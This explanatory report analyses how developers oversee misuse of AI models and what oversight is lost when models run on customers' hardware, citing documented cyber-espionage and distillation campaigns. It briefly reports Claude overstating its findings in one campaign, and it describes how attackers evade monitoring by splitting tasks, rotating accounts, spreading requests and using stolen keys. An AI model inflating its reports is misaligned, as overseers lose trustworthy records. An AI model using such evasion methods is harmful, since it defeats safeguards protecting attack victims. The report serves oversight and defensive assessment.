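# Misuse Oversight of AI Models Running on Customers' Own Hardware

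## Who runs the model, and where

Misuse oversight means finding out whether people are using an AI model to do harm, such as writing malicious software, and stopping them if they are. Developers of the leading commercial models have mostly done this on machines they administer, where they can inspect requests as they arrive and cut off customers who break the rules. This is no longer the case for every customer. Google began selling its Gemini models for use inside customers' own buildings in 2025, and Amazon and Anthropic did the same with Claude in December 2026. What a developer can still observe and control in such a deployment depends partly on where the machines are, but much more on who runs them.

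A language model such as Claude or Gemini is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer finds these numbers through training, a long and costly computation over huge amounts of text. Running the model is called inference. A computer takes an input (the prompt), does arithmetic on it with the weights, and produces an output (the completion). Anyone who has the weights in readable form and enough suitable chips can run, copy and alter the model, including retraining it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Most customers never have access to the weights. Their software sends prompts over the network to a programming interface (API) and gets completions back.

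On-premises deployment means inference on hardware inside the customer's own facility. The term conflates whose building the hardware is in with who operates it, meaning who administers the machines and the software the model runs on. A safeguards team has to keep these separate, because a bank, for example, may own the building but have no administrator's password for the servers in it.

A model described as running on a customer's premises may be in a building that belongs to another company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, counts rented space in a shared data centre as the customer's own, according to its *AWS AI Factories FAQs*. Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, goes further. Its press release in StorageNewsletter, *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), offers Gemini "on-premises" to customers who will run it on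 their own infrastructure in Cirrascale's data centres. An assessor who reads "on-premises" in a contract therefore still has to ask where the hardware is located.

Five arrangements cover most of what is on sale, here in order of how much the developer gives up:

| Arrangement | Where the hardware is | Operator | What leaves the developer's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted | Data centres the developer owns or rents | Developer | Nothing |
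| Cloud-hosted | A cloud company's data centres | Cloud company | The running of the model and the traffic through it |
| Vendor-operated on site | The customer's building | Cloud or hardware company | The same, plus physical custody of the machines |
| Customer-operated, sealed weights | The customer's building | Customer | Administration as well; the weights stay encrypted except inside protected hardware |
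| Customer-operated, readable weights | Wherever the customer likes | Customer | Everything, including the weights |

No matter who operates it, hardware on a customer's site can be air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside.

### The same model under two operators

Developer-hosted and cloud-hosted models are easy to confuse because a customer can buy both from the same cloud company. AWS, for example, offers Claude in two ways. According to AWS's documentation, Anthropic runs the inference for Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS provides the login, access controls and billing. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from many developers, AWS runs the inference itself. Anthropic's documentation lists the "inference data processor" as Anthropic for the first and AWS for the second. A customer who switches from Claude Platform on AWS to Bedrock sends its prompts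 to Amazon's systems instead of Anthropic's, even though the model and the invoice may be the same.

OpenAI's models are on Bedrock too. When they arrived, InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS's own controls, including its audit-logging service, apply to calls to them, and that OpenAI says model providers do not receive customer data. So the developer gives up much of its oversight even when the model isn't running on the customer's own hardware.

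### Claude in AWS AI Factories

An AI Factory is a set of AWS machines that AWS installs and runs in a customer's data centre. AWS launched the service on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Introducing AWS AI Factories*, 2025). It added Claude a year later, at its re:Invent conference in Las Vegas, though sources differ by a day on the date. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) is dated 2 December, but EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) appeared on the afternoon of 1 December. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) gives the date as 1 December because the news site TechCrunch placed the announcement on a Tuesday.

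The customer supplies space, power and cooling, and AWS supplies the AI chips (its own Trainium or Nvidia's GPUs), networking, storage and Bedrock software. AWS also operates the infrastructure and says that only its own personnel may do so. Installation takes roughly three to six months once the data centre is ready. The buyer can be a single company or what AWS calls a trusted community, such as several agencies of one government, each with its own account. This matters for misuse oversight because the "customer" on a contract may be a dozen organisations with different staff and rules.

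Amazon says inference runs on hardware in the customer's data centre, inside the customer's security perimeter. Each AI Factory is still connected to a parent Region, one of the geographic clusters of data centres that make up AWS's public cloud, and the customer's administrators manage the factory through that Region's console and API. AWS separates this management traffic from the data plane, the part of the system that handles prompts and completions. The data plane stays inside the factory unless the customer connects it to a service in the Region, such as storage.

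So an outside connection exists, and a developer could in principle use it to learn something about usage. It is unclear what data the connection carries today. KBY Technologies advises buyers to ask AWS in writing "which logs, metrics or telemetry leave our premises". *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the launch, found no description from AWS or Anthropic of a version that runs without any network.

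Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that customers can choose from Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and that Claude Fable, the most capable of the four, is available in a limited number of regions. Neither company has published a price.

"Zero Operator Access" is the phrase that matters most for oversight. It describes a property of Nitro, the hardware and firmware underneath AWS's servers. AWS says there is "no mechanism" for its personnel or systems to log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a running instance or access customer data on encrypted storage. Nitro v7, the newest version, applies this protection to work on Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. Amazon adds that Bedrock supports it during inference and that model providers have no access to customer content. *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context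 and on-prem Anthropic* (Albertson, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying in a keynote, "Not even Amazon employees can access your data."

If that is right, AWS operates machines whose contents it cannot read. It can replace a failed chip or update the firmware, but nobody at AWS or Anthropic can go back and read a suspicious conversation. Software inside the boundary could still check prompts automatically. The companies sell this privacy as a benefit, but it would hide a misuser's prompts as well as it protects a law firm's client files. Cornelißen looked for an independent check of Zero Operator Access and found none, so for now its strength has to be taken on trust.

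AWS and Anthropic have promised a lot about who can read the customer's data and much less about who can read the weights. Cornelißen notes that neither company addresses who holds the weights, and that nobody suggests the customer may keep them. Amazon says only that AWS meets security requirements that Anthropic set. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic allowed on-premises use. Nitro v7's isolation could plausibly also keep the weights from the customer, but this is a guess, and an assessor should ask for a written answer.

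Less is public about OpenAI's models on the same service. The AWS product page offers "Anthropic Claude and OpenAI models" with inference entirely within the customer's data centre, and *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported on 3 December that both are becoming available, with the choice varying by geography. Neither source names particular OpenAI models. *OpenAI and AWS expand partnership at re:Invent* (OpenAI, 2026) lists Astra, the coding tool Codex and a specialised cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, as available to AWS customers. But a listing on Bedrock in the cloud does not show that a model also runs on site, a difference that would matter a great deal for GPT-6 Cyber.

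### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google did this earlier, starting with customers who need more secrecy. Google Distributed Cloud is a managed system for customers' own sites. In announcing Gemini's arrival on it, Shirodkar (2025) said the system scales from a single server to hundreds of racks and comes in connected and air-gapped forms. By August 2025, Gemini was generally available on the air-gapped form but only in preview on the connected one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). In April 2026, Google Cloud was still offering its latest Gemini Flash models to connected customers as a preview.

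The air-gapped form lacks the kind of link that the AI Factory has. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* documentation describes it as "completely disconnected from the public internet and Google Cloud". Google sells it as data-centre racks or rugged field appliances. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that an October 2026 update let defence and intelligence users search local text, audio and video with Gemini. No information about those searches can reach Google over a network, because the system has no outside connection.

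Google's documentation also describes the hardware and software as operating "entirely within your sovereign perimeter", which specifies where the system runs but not who operates it. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* cover partners who resell the system or supply it to others, so the organisation that signs with Google may not be the one entering the prompts.

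Google plans to bring Gemini to a related product, Google Cloud Dedicated, which is for European and other customers who want independence from foreign control. It has given no launch date. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that local partners operate this cloud themselves, can keep it running for 12 months while disconnected from Google, and can block Google's updates in extreme cases. A developer in this position cannot count on delivering a fix, so it may have less control than Anthropic has over an AI Factory in a bank's basement, even though the hardware need not be in the customer's building.

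### Customers who run the machines themselves

In the last two arrangements the customer is the administrator, and they differ in whether the customer can read the weights. Sealed weights rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data from the machine's own administrator. The nearest commercial example is again Cirrascale's. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), a reposted news story, describes a Dell-made appliance with eight Nvidia GPUs that runs Gemini disconnected and "wrapped in confidential" computing, the industry's term for this protection. One news story is thin evidence for a whole category, and this one leaves unclear who administers the appliance from day to day. Sealed weights under a customer's own administration look more like an emerging product than an established one.

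Models with readable weights are more common. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for others to download. Amazon released one, Ergo, in the same week that it brought Claude on site. *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (Moore, 2026) presents it as an American entry in the field, and *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) counts a new open-weight model among the conference's main launches. A customer who downloads such a model can run it on its own hardware with no vendor involved. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has no technical means of detecting a breach or switching the model off.

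Cornelißen recommends open models for this reason. By that analysis, running Claude on premises much better addresses a customer's concern about whether the provider can see its data, but not its concern about whether it can carry on if the provider no longer wants to serve it or is no longer allowed to. A safeguards team would see this dependence as useful, because Anthropic's power to stop serving a customer is one of the few controls that putting the hardware in the customer's building does not automatically remove.

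### Why customers want this

The most common reason for running a model on site is legal limits on where data may be kept. Amazon names three organisations "looking to bring" Claude on site: Akbank, a Turkish bank; Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company; and Forlex, a Brazilian maker of legal software. (Wheatley says Akbank already uses it, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's wording.) Akbank has to follow local rules on where its data is kept, and Petrobras cites regulatory requirements. Some of the demand comes from customers' own policies instead. KBY Technologies points out that British data-protection law does not require data to stay in the country, but that many public bodies and regulated firms have policies stricter than the law. It helps to establish early in any negotiation over monitoring whether a restriction comes from law or policy, because the customer can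 relax only its own policy.

Professional confidentiality is another reason to keep data on site. Brazilian law firms have strict duties of secrecy, so many need client data to stay in their own data centres, according to Forlex's co-chief executive, whom AWS quotes on its product page. Companies that guard their source code have similar concerns. Some providers offer zero data retention, under which they keep no prompts or outputs after processing a request, but Cornelißen cites a remark in The Register, a technology news site, that this is "a promise rather than a technical barrier". Classified work needs still stricter protection, which is why there are air-gapped products and why AWS is willing to agree nationality or security-clearance requirements for the staff who work on site.

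Some customers mainly want speed. A manufacturer that Google Cloud quotes runs Gemini locally to analyse factory sensor data in real time. Such a customer may not object to sending usage records to the developer an hour later. A defence ministry could never do that, though it might buy the same hardware.

Developers have their own reason to agree. Сизов observes that companies increasingly adopt open models because they can run them on their own machines without having to trust an AI lab, and that AI Factories let Anthropic into data centres that a closed model could not otherwise enter. The effect on oversight depends on what the customer would have used instead. If it would have used Claude over Anthropic's API, the developer loses some oversight by moving on site. If it would have downloaded an open-weight model, even a weakly monitored Claude may allow more oversight, although it may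 also give the customer a more capable model.

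## What a developer can see and do when it hosts the model

A developer that runs its own model handles every prompt and completion. It usually also knows which account sent each prompt and who pays for that account. It can therefore start from one suspicious request and review the rest of the account's activity, and sometimes find other accounts that the same people use. It can act on what it finds because it controls the machines, the logins and the safeguards.

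The steps below are listed roughly in the order a case of misuse passes through them. The last column matters most for on-premises deployment, because moving the model onto the customer's hardware can leave different companies holding the data for different steps. This happens to a small extent even when the developer runs the model, as on Claude Platform on AWS.

| Step | Data it needs | Who has to hold the data |
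|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment checks | Names, phone numbers, payment cards, devices, network addresses | Whoever signs up and bills the customer |
| Per-request screening | One prompt and its completion, readable for a moment | Whoever runs the inference software |
| Retention | Prompts and completions, with account and time | Whoever runs the storage |
| Cross-request monitoring | The stored traffic, plus account details that link it | One party with access to both |
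| Human review | Flagged conversations and their context | A party whose staff may read them |
| Blocking or throttling | The screening result, while the request is waiting | Whoever controls the path to the model |
| Suspension | A list of the accounts that belong to the misuser | Whoever issues logins and API keys |
| Warning victims | The targets' names, which appear in the traffic | Whoever reviews the case |
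| Informing other developers | Network addresses, account details, a summary of the behaviour | Whoever reviews the case |
| Retraining classifiers | Confirmed examples of misuse | Whoever trains the classifiers |

### Knowing who the customer is

Oversight starts when a customer signs up. A phone number or payment card can show that two accounts belong to the same person, though it reveals little about whether that person intends harm. OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share one device or payment card around 2 November 2026, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Such a limit makes a large network of accounts more expensive to run, since each new group needs another card and device.

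Location is easier to fake. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation that connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes users who also disguised themselves with foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and third-party services. Sign-up data is therefore weak evidence against a careful adversary, and a developer has to compare it with what the account does. The Russian operators, for instance, wrote most of their prompts in Russian.

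A developer can also use a customer's identity to lift restrictions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a verification programme at Anthropic for people who defend computer systems. Much of their work looks like an attacker's, and verification lets them continue tasks that Anthropic would otherwise restrict. A developer can only make such an exception if it knows who is asking.

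### Screening and storing requests

Per-request screening automatically checks one prompt and its output in isolation. The usual tool is a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as "ordinary coding" and "malware development". According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic uses real-time screening on its most capable models to block prohibited activity such as ransomware development. They also mention probes, which are generally small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it runs. A probe has to run alongside the weights, so a developer can rely on one only if it trusts whoever controls the inference software.

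Screening is separate from the model's own refusals. Training builds the tendency to refuse into the weights, so any copy of the weights includes it. A screening classifier works only if someone keeps it running and sends the traffic through it.

A developer can screen requests even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because screening needs the text only for a moment. Every step after screening requires stored text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, for example, sets a 30-day retention period for the company's most capable models. The length of this period limits how much of a slow campaign an investigator can reconstruct, since the earliest requests may be deleted before anything looks wrong.

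### Why requests have to be linked

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. The individual requests in an espionage or extortion campaign can also look harmless.

Some arithmetic shows how much difference linking can make. Suppose that one account in 100,000 is malicious, and that a malicious account is 1.3 times as likely as an innocent one to send a certain kind of suspicious request. This is a weak signal, such as a question about how a particular security product works. Before any requests arrive, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 99,999. By Bayes' rule, each suspicious request multiplies the odds by 1.3, so after *n* of them:

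odds = (1 / 99,999) × 1.3ⁿ, and probability = odds / (1 + odds)

| Linked suspicious requests | Probability that the account is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013% |
| 10 | 0.014% |
| 20 | 0.19% |
| 30 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 26.5% |
| 50 | 83% |

One request barely changes the probability. Forty requests multiply the odds by about 36,000, which raises the probability to roughly 26%. About three in four accounts with this record are still innocent, so it would justify a closer look but not an automatic ban. If the developer had deleted the first twenty requests, the probability would be 0.19%, and probably nobody would look at the account.

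The calculation assumes that requests are independent given the kind of account that sent them, so an innocent account that has sent one suspicious request is no more likely than before to send another. Real customers' requests don't fit this assumption. For example, a company may hire a penetration tester to look for weaknesses in its systems, and a tester who asks one such question will ask dozens more that day for the same job. If forty requests carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the true probability is 0.014%, and the estimate of 26.5% is nearly 2,000 times too high. If a single innocent job fully explains all forty, they provide no more evidence than one request.

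Dependence between requests can also make the estimate too low. Requests that are each unremarkable may together form an obvious attack on a named company, and multiplying their separate weights misses this. A good monitoring system therefore has to consider the requests together as well as count them.

The developer also needs to count the requests that don't look suspicious. Suppose 10% of an innocent account's requests look suspicious, against 13% of a malicious account's (the same ratio of 1.3). An account with 40 suspicious requests out of 400 exactly matches the innocent rate, so counting all 400 makes it less likely to be malicious than it seemed before any were examined. An operator that passes on only the flagged requests, without the total, could badly mislead the developer.

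An attacker can also defeat this kind of monitoring by spreading forty requests over forty accounts, which leaves each account at 0.0013%. The developer then has to link the accounts through shared payment cards, devices, network addresses or wording, so cross-request monitoring needs the identity data as well as the traffic.

Software can do part of this without staff reading conversations. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations with identifying details left out, groups similar summaries and shows analysts descriptions of the groups. It works well for finding many accounts doing the same odd thing, even something nobody had thought to write a classifier for. It works less well for finding one careful attacker, because it protects privacy by hiding groups below a minimum size. Clio reduces how much people see, but it has to process readable conversations,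 so somebody still has to hold the data.

### From a flag to a response

A person usually has to decide what an automated flag means. For the models covered by its 30-day rule, Anthropic says its staff cannot read stored conversations by default. When an automated system flags a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and each time they do so is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

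Reviewers also have to decide which cases to take first. Guru and colleagues score accounts from 0 to 100 on three things: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They add the three components. Multiplying them would give a score of zero to an account that had built working malware but had no known victim, which is the kind of account a developer wants to find early. The score draws on activity in Anthropic's chat product, its coding tool and its API, so a company with records from only one of them could not reproduce it.

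A developer's quickest responses are to block a request or throttle an account (limit how fast it can send requests). Suspending the account stops it altogether, but the people behind it may return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after earlier action against it.

Other responses help people who are not customers. If an attacker names a company in a prompt, or the model processes files stolen from it, the developer may learn of the break-in before the company does and can warn it. The developer can also share the attacker's network addresses and habits with other developers and governments, which can then search their own records for them. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic shares such details regularly. The developer also uses confirmed cases as examples to improve its classifiers. Because it hosts the model,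 it can deploy an improved classifier without waiting for customers to install an update.

### Three documented cases

The first is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it targeted about 30 organisations, and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators pretended to work for security firms and split the campaign into tasks that looked legitimate individually.

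Sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, far faster than people could work by hand. Far more data went into the model than came out as text, a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems that would give earlier warning.

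This is good evidence that linking requests works, but the detection came late. Anthropic concedes that the false story worked long enough to launch the campaign. The stored traffic was also an unreliable record of the damage, because Claude's outputs often overstated its findings and sometimes listed passwords that did not work. An investigator who relied on the transcripts alone would have counted too many victims.

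Counting suspicious activities would not have singled this group out either. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but found that it used 30 catalogued attack techniques and that dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because it had the model carry out the stages of an attack one after another with little human help.

The second case, in Anthropic's 2026 report, involved roughly fifty organisations in fields including education, retail, energy, health care and government. Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, used Claude to carry out several tasks at once. They took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and got into a retailer's live systems. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

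Anthropic does not explain in this case study what first drew its attention, so the case is weaker evidence about detection than the 2025 one, but it shows how much a developer can piece together afterwards. The separate lines of work shared tools and infrastructure, and the operators kept records that let them continue a campaign from one session to the next. Thirteen AI agents collected material on a schedule, including while their owners were away. A reviewer who saw only one of these sessions might have found nothing more than some web research or a software test.

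OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI withholds from users. Rivals can use such text to train their own models, a practice known as distillation, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign, which started at a low volume in early July, and disrupted it on 28 July. OpenAI closed the accounts, fixed the flaws that had exposed the reasoning, and shared its findings with governments and other companies.

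In *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Downing (2026) reports a smaller count, apparently for part of the same campaign, of 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts, or an average of four per account. In the worked example, an account with four suspicious requests would have only about a 0.003% probability of being malicious, so a developer that considered each account on its own would have had very little evidence to act on.

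Finding that accounts work together is easier than proving who controls them. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, were behind parts of the campaign, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that it gave no hard evidence. OpenAI can ban a network without knowing who runs it, and it says it often does. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI closes thousands of coordinated accounts in a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. That figure comes from OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes both protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns.

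### Where hosted monitoring falls short

Even with all of these tools, a developer sees only some of the misuse. An assessor who compares an on-premises deployment with perfect monitoring will overstate how much oversight the developer loses when the model runs on a customer's hardware.

A developer that hosts the model can also ban users by mistake. On 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning, 机器之心 reported that evening. Many had shared or resold access, but some said they had done neither, including people who only used the free version to read academic papers. OpenAI had not commented, so it is hard to know how many complaints were justified. It did admit a mistake in an earlier case, when it closed a security researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse" and restored it eleven days later with an apology. Banning whole networks makes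 such errors more harmful, because the developer may close the account of someone unconnected to the misuse on the basis of one wrong link.

The published cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and investigators had identified them. Because the sample includes only banned accounts, it cannot show how many innocent customers the same safeguards flagged.

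It also cannot show how many attackers went undetected. The share of those accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers are asking for more dangerous help, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Misuse can also continue for a long time. Antoniuk reports that an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven fake journalists. Nearly 100 of these articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts.

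Developers sometimes need outsiders to alert them to misuse. After a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian operations abroad, Anthropic found an account producing daily pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. It then built automated detection for similar behaviour.

Stolen credentials make it harder to link an account to a person. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked political parties and media organisations for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the malicious requests with those of the keys' owners. The activist gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets. In such a case the payment details identify the victim of the theft, and the owner's normal requests make the suspicious ones harder to spot. Suspending the key stops the attack but also cuts off the customer it was stolen from.

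A developer also sees only what passes through its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then relies on public reporting and data from other companies. A developer that hosts the model can see the planning of such an operation well but its effects poorly.

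Many customers reasonably object to monitoring of any kind. In its account of the fifty-organisation case, Anthropic reports that one operator was interviewing for a job at a security company. It does not explain how it learned this, but if the information came from conversations with Claude, the same access would reveal an innocent customer's job interviews just as easily. Stored conversations are also worth stealing. When OpenAI described the distillation campaign, it took care to say that the operators had not gained direct access to any of them.

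Zero data retention (ZDR) is the main concession to these objections, and it removes much of the oversight that hosting gives the developer. The older safeguards for ZDR customers screen requests one at a time (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*), so they can miss an attack whose steps each look harmless. The fair comparison for an on-premises deployment is the monitoring that the same customer would have accepted from a hosted model. When a bank moves on site, little cross-request monitoring is lost if the bank already had ZDR, but all of it could be lost if the developer used to store and analyse the bank's traffic.

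## What is lost in each kind of on-premises deployment

The table below shows who can carry out each function of hosted oversight under the five arrangements. "Kept" means the developer can carry out the function alone. An entry names another party if that party holds the data or controls. "Lost" means that nobody can carry out the function, or that different organisations would first have to combine their data or tools. The last column assumes that the developer has published the weights.

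| Kind of loss | Function | Developer-hosted | Cloud-hosted | Vendor-operated on site | Customer-operated, sealed weights | Customer-operated, readable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | Identity checks on users | Kept | Cloud company | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Sight | Per-request screening | Kept | Cloud company | Cloud company | Customer | Customer |
| Sight | Retention | Kept | Cloud company | Customer | Customer | Customer |
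| Sight | Cross-request monitoring of one customer | Kept | Cloud company | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Sight | Comparison across customers | Kept | Cloud company | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Sight | Human review | Kept | Cloud company | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Power | Blocking or throttling | Kept | Cloud company | Cloud company | Customer | Customer |
| Power | Cutting off a whole customer | Kept | Cloud company | Cloud company | Lost | Lost |
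| Power | Changing the safeguards | Kept | Cloud company | Cloud company | Customer | Customer |
| Power | Warning victims | Kept | Cloud company | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Learning | Informing other developers | Kept | Cloud company | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Learning | Retraining classifiers on confirmed cases | Kept | Cloud company | Lost | Lost | Lost |

These entries show who could act, whether or not they do. For example, AWS could screen prompts automatically in an AI Factory, but an assessor should ask whether it does and who receives the alerts. If the weights are sealed, the developer might be able to seal a classifier in with the model or make the licence expire, which would improve some entries in that column. A customer who can read the weights can ignore or remove any such safeguard.

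The developer can lose three things: sight of what people ask the model to do, the power to stop a use it knows about, and the ability to learn from misuse at one site and improve the safeguards at others. These losses do not always come together. If a bank sent Anthropic the full transcript of an attack, Anthropic would regain sight and learning for that case, but it would still need the bank or AWS to lock the attacker out. The loss of learning is the easiest to miss in a negotiation, because it harms customers other than the one negotiating. Anthropic improved its classifiers after the 2025 espionage campaign, and customers who had never heard of the campaign benefited. If the same attack had taken place inside one company's data centre, the next target might have faced it with the old classifiers.

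Comparing activity across customers is the only kind of monitoring that a single customer cannot do, however willing it is. A bank's security team can see that one employee sent 300 questions about breaking into networks, but not whether penetration testers at other banks do the same. It also cannot tell when an attacker is active at several companies. Suppose an attacker sends two suspicious requests from each of twenty companies. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, each company would estimate a 0.0017% chance that the sender is malicious. Forty linked requests imply a 26% chance, but only a party that can see the requests from all twenty companies, and has some reason to link them, such as the same malware in each set, could reach that estimate.

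### When the operator changes and when the hardware moves

In the table, the developer loses all of its oversight when a cloud company takes over the inference, before any hardware moves to the customer's building. Amazon Bedrock is a good test of this because the rules on who can read Claude traffic there changed in 2026, while the hardware stayed in AWS's data centres.

For Claude models before Fable 5, prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS and Anthropic saw none of them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). When Fable 5 arrived in June 2026, customers could use it only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS told customers that Anthropic required this. AWS's documentation now labels that data-sharing setting "legacy" and describes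 another in which AWS staff do the review within AWS's systems and the developer sees nothing. Anthropic also says that data retained through Bedrock stays with AWS.

So Anthropic gained visibility into some cloud-hosted traffic and then apparently gave it up, both through settings and contract terms. Visibility also depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, so an investigator has no ordinary requests to compare it with.

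Moving the same service into an AI Factory mainly reduces what AWS can see, since Anthropic had already lost most of its visibility. On Bedrock, AWS can store traffic from many customers and let reviewers read some of it. In an AI Factory the prompts stay on the customer's site, and Amazon says that Zero Operator Access applies during inference. It is unclear how this fits with Anthropic's rule requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models "on every platform where these models are offered". Some eligible organisations are exempt. For the rest, an assessor should ask where an AI Factory stores Fable traffic and who may read it. AWS makes an exception to Zero Operator Access for abuse detection in its cloud, but a customer may not expect the same exception on its own premises.

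The evidence therefore suggests that what the developer can see depends more on who operates the system than on where it runs. Location still matters, because lost visibility is harder to restore when the system runs on the customer's premises. AWS could give Anthropic access on Bedrock by changing a setting, but for an on-site system it would have to send out data that the customer bought the system to keep in-house.

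### What classified deployments show

Classified US government systems provide the best public evidence, because the parties had to describe them in a lawsuit. The defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The dispute began when the Department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions. In March 2026 the Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing in part that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

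In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, gives the fullest account. Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. It cannot view prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Its usage policy for this work is purely contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

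Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The data for a basic form of oversight therefore exists, but the developer cannot act on it. An assessor who asks only whether the deployment "has monitoring" would correctly be told yes, but would not learn about these limits.

These facts come largely from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had an interest in showing that it was powerless. But the government had the opposite interest and did not rebut them, and by August it had backed away from its claim about secret access. The agencies' behaviour is also consistent with Anthropic's account, because they turned Claude off themselves after the president ordered them to stop using it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, while the Department of War gave itself up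 to 180 days. A developer that wanted to end such a deployment over misuse would presumably depend on the agencies to turn the model off.

The California court set aside one designation, but on 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld another under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges answered the kill-switch point by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

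The appeals court's point concerns the one technical power Anthropic retains, which is to decide how the next model behaves. This is a slow way to deal with misuse because Claude cannot be patched like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud suppliers test before they approve it. Until then, the old model keeps running unchanged.

### OpenAI's case for staying in the cloud

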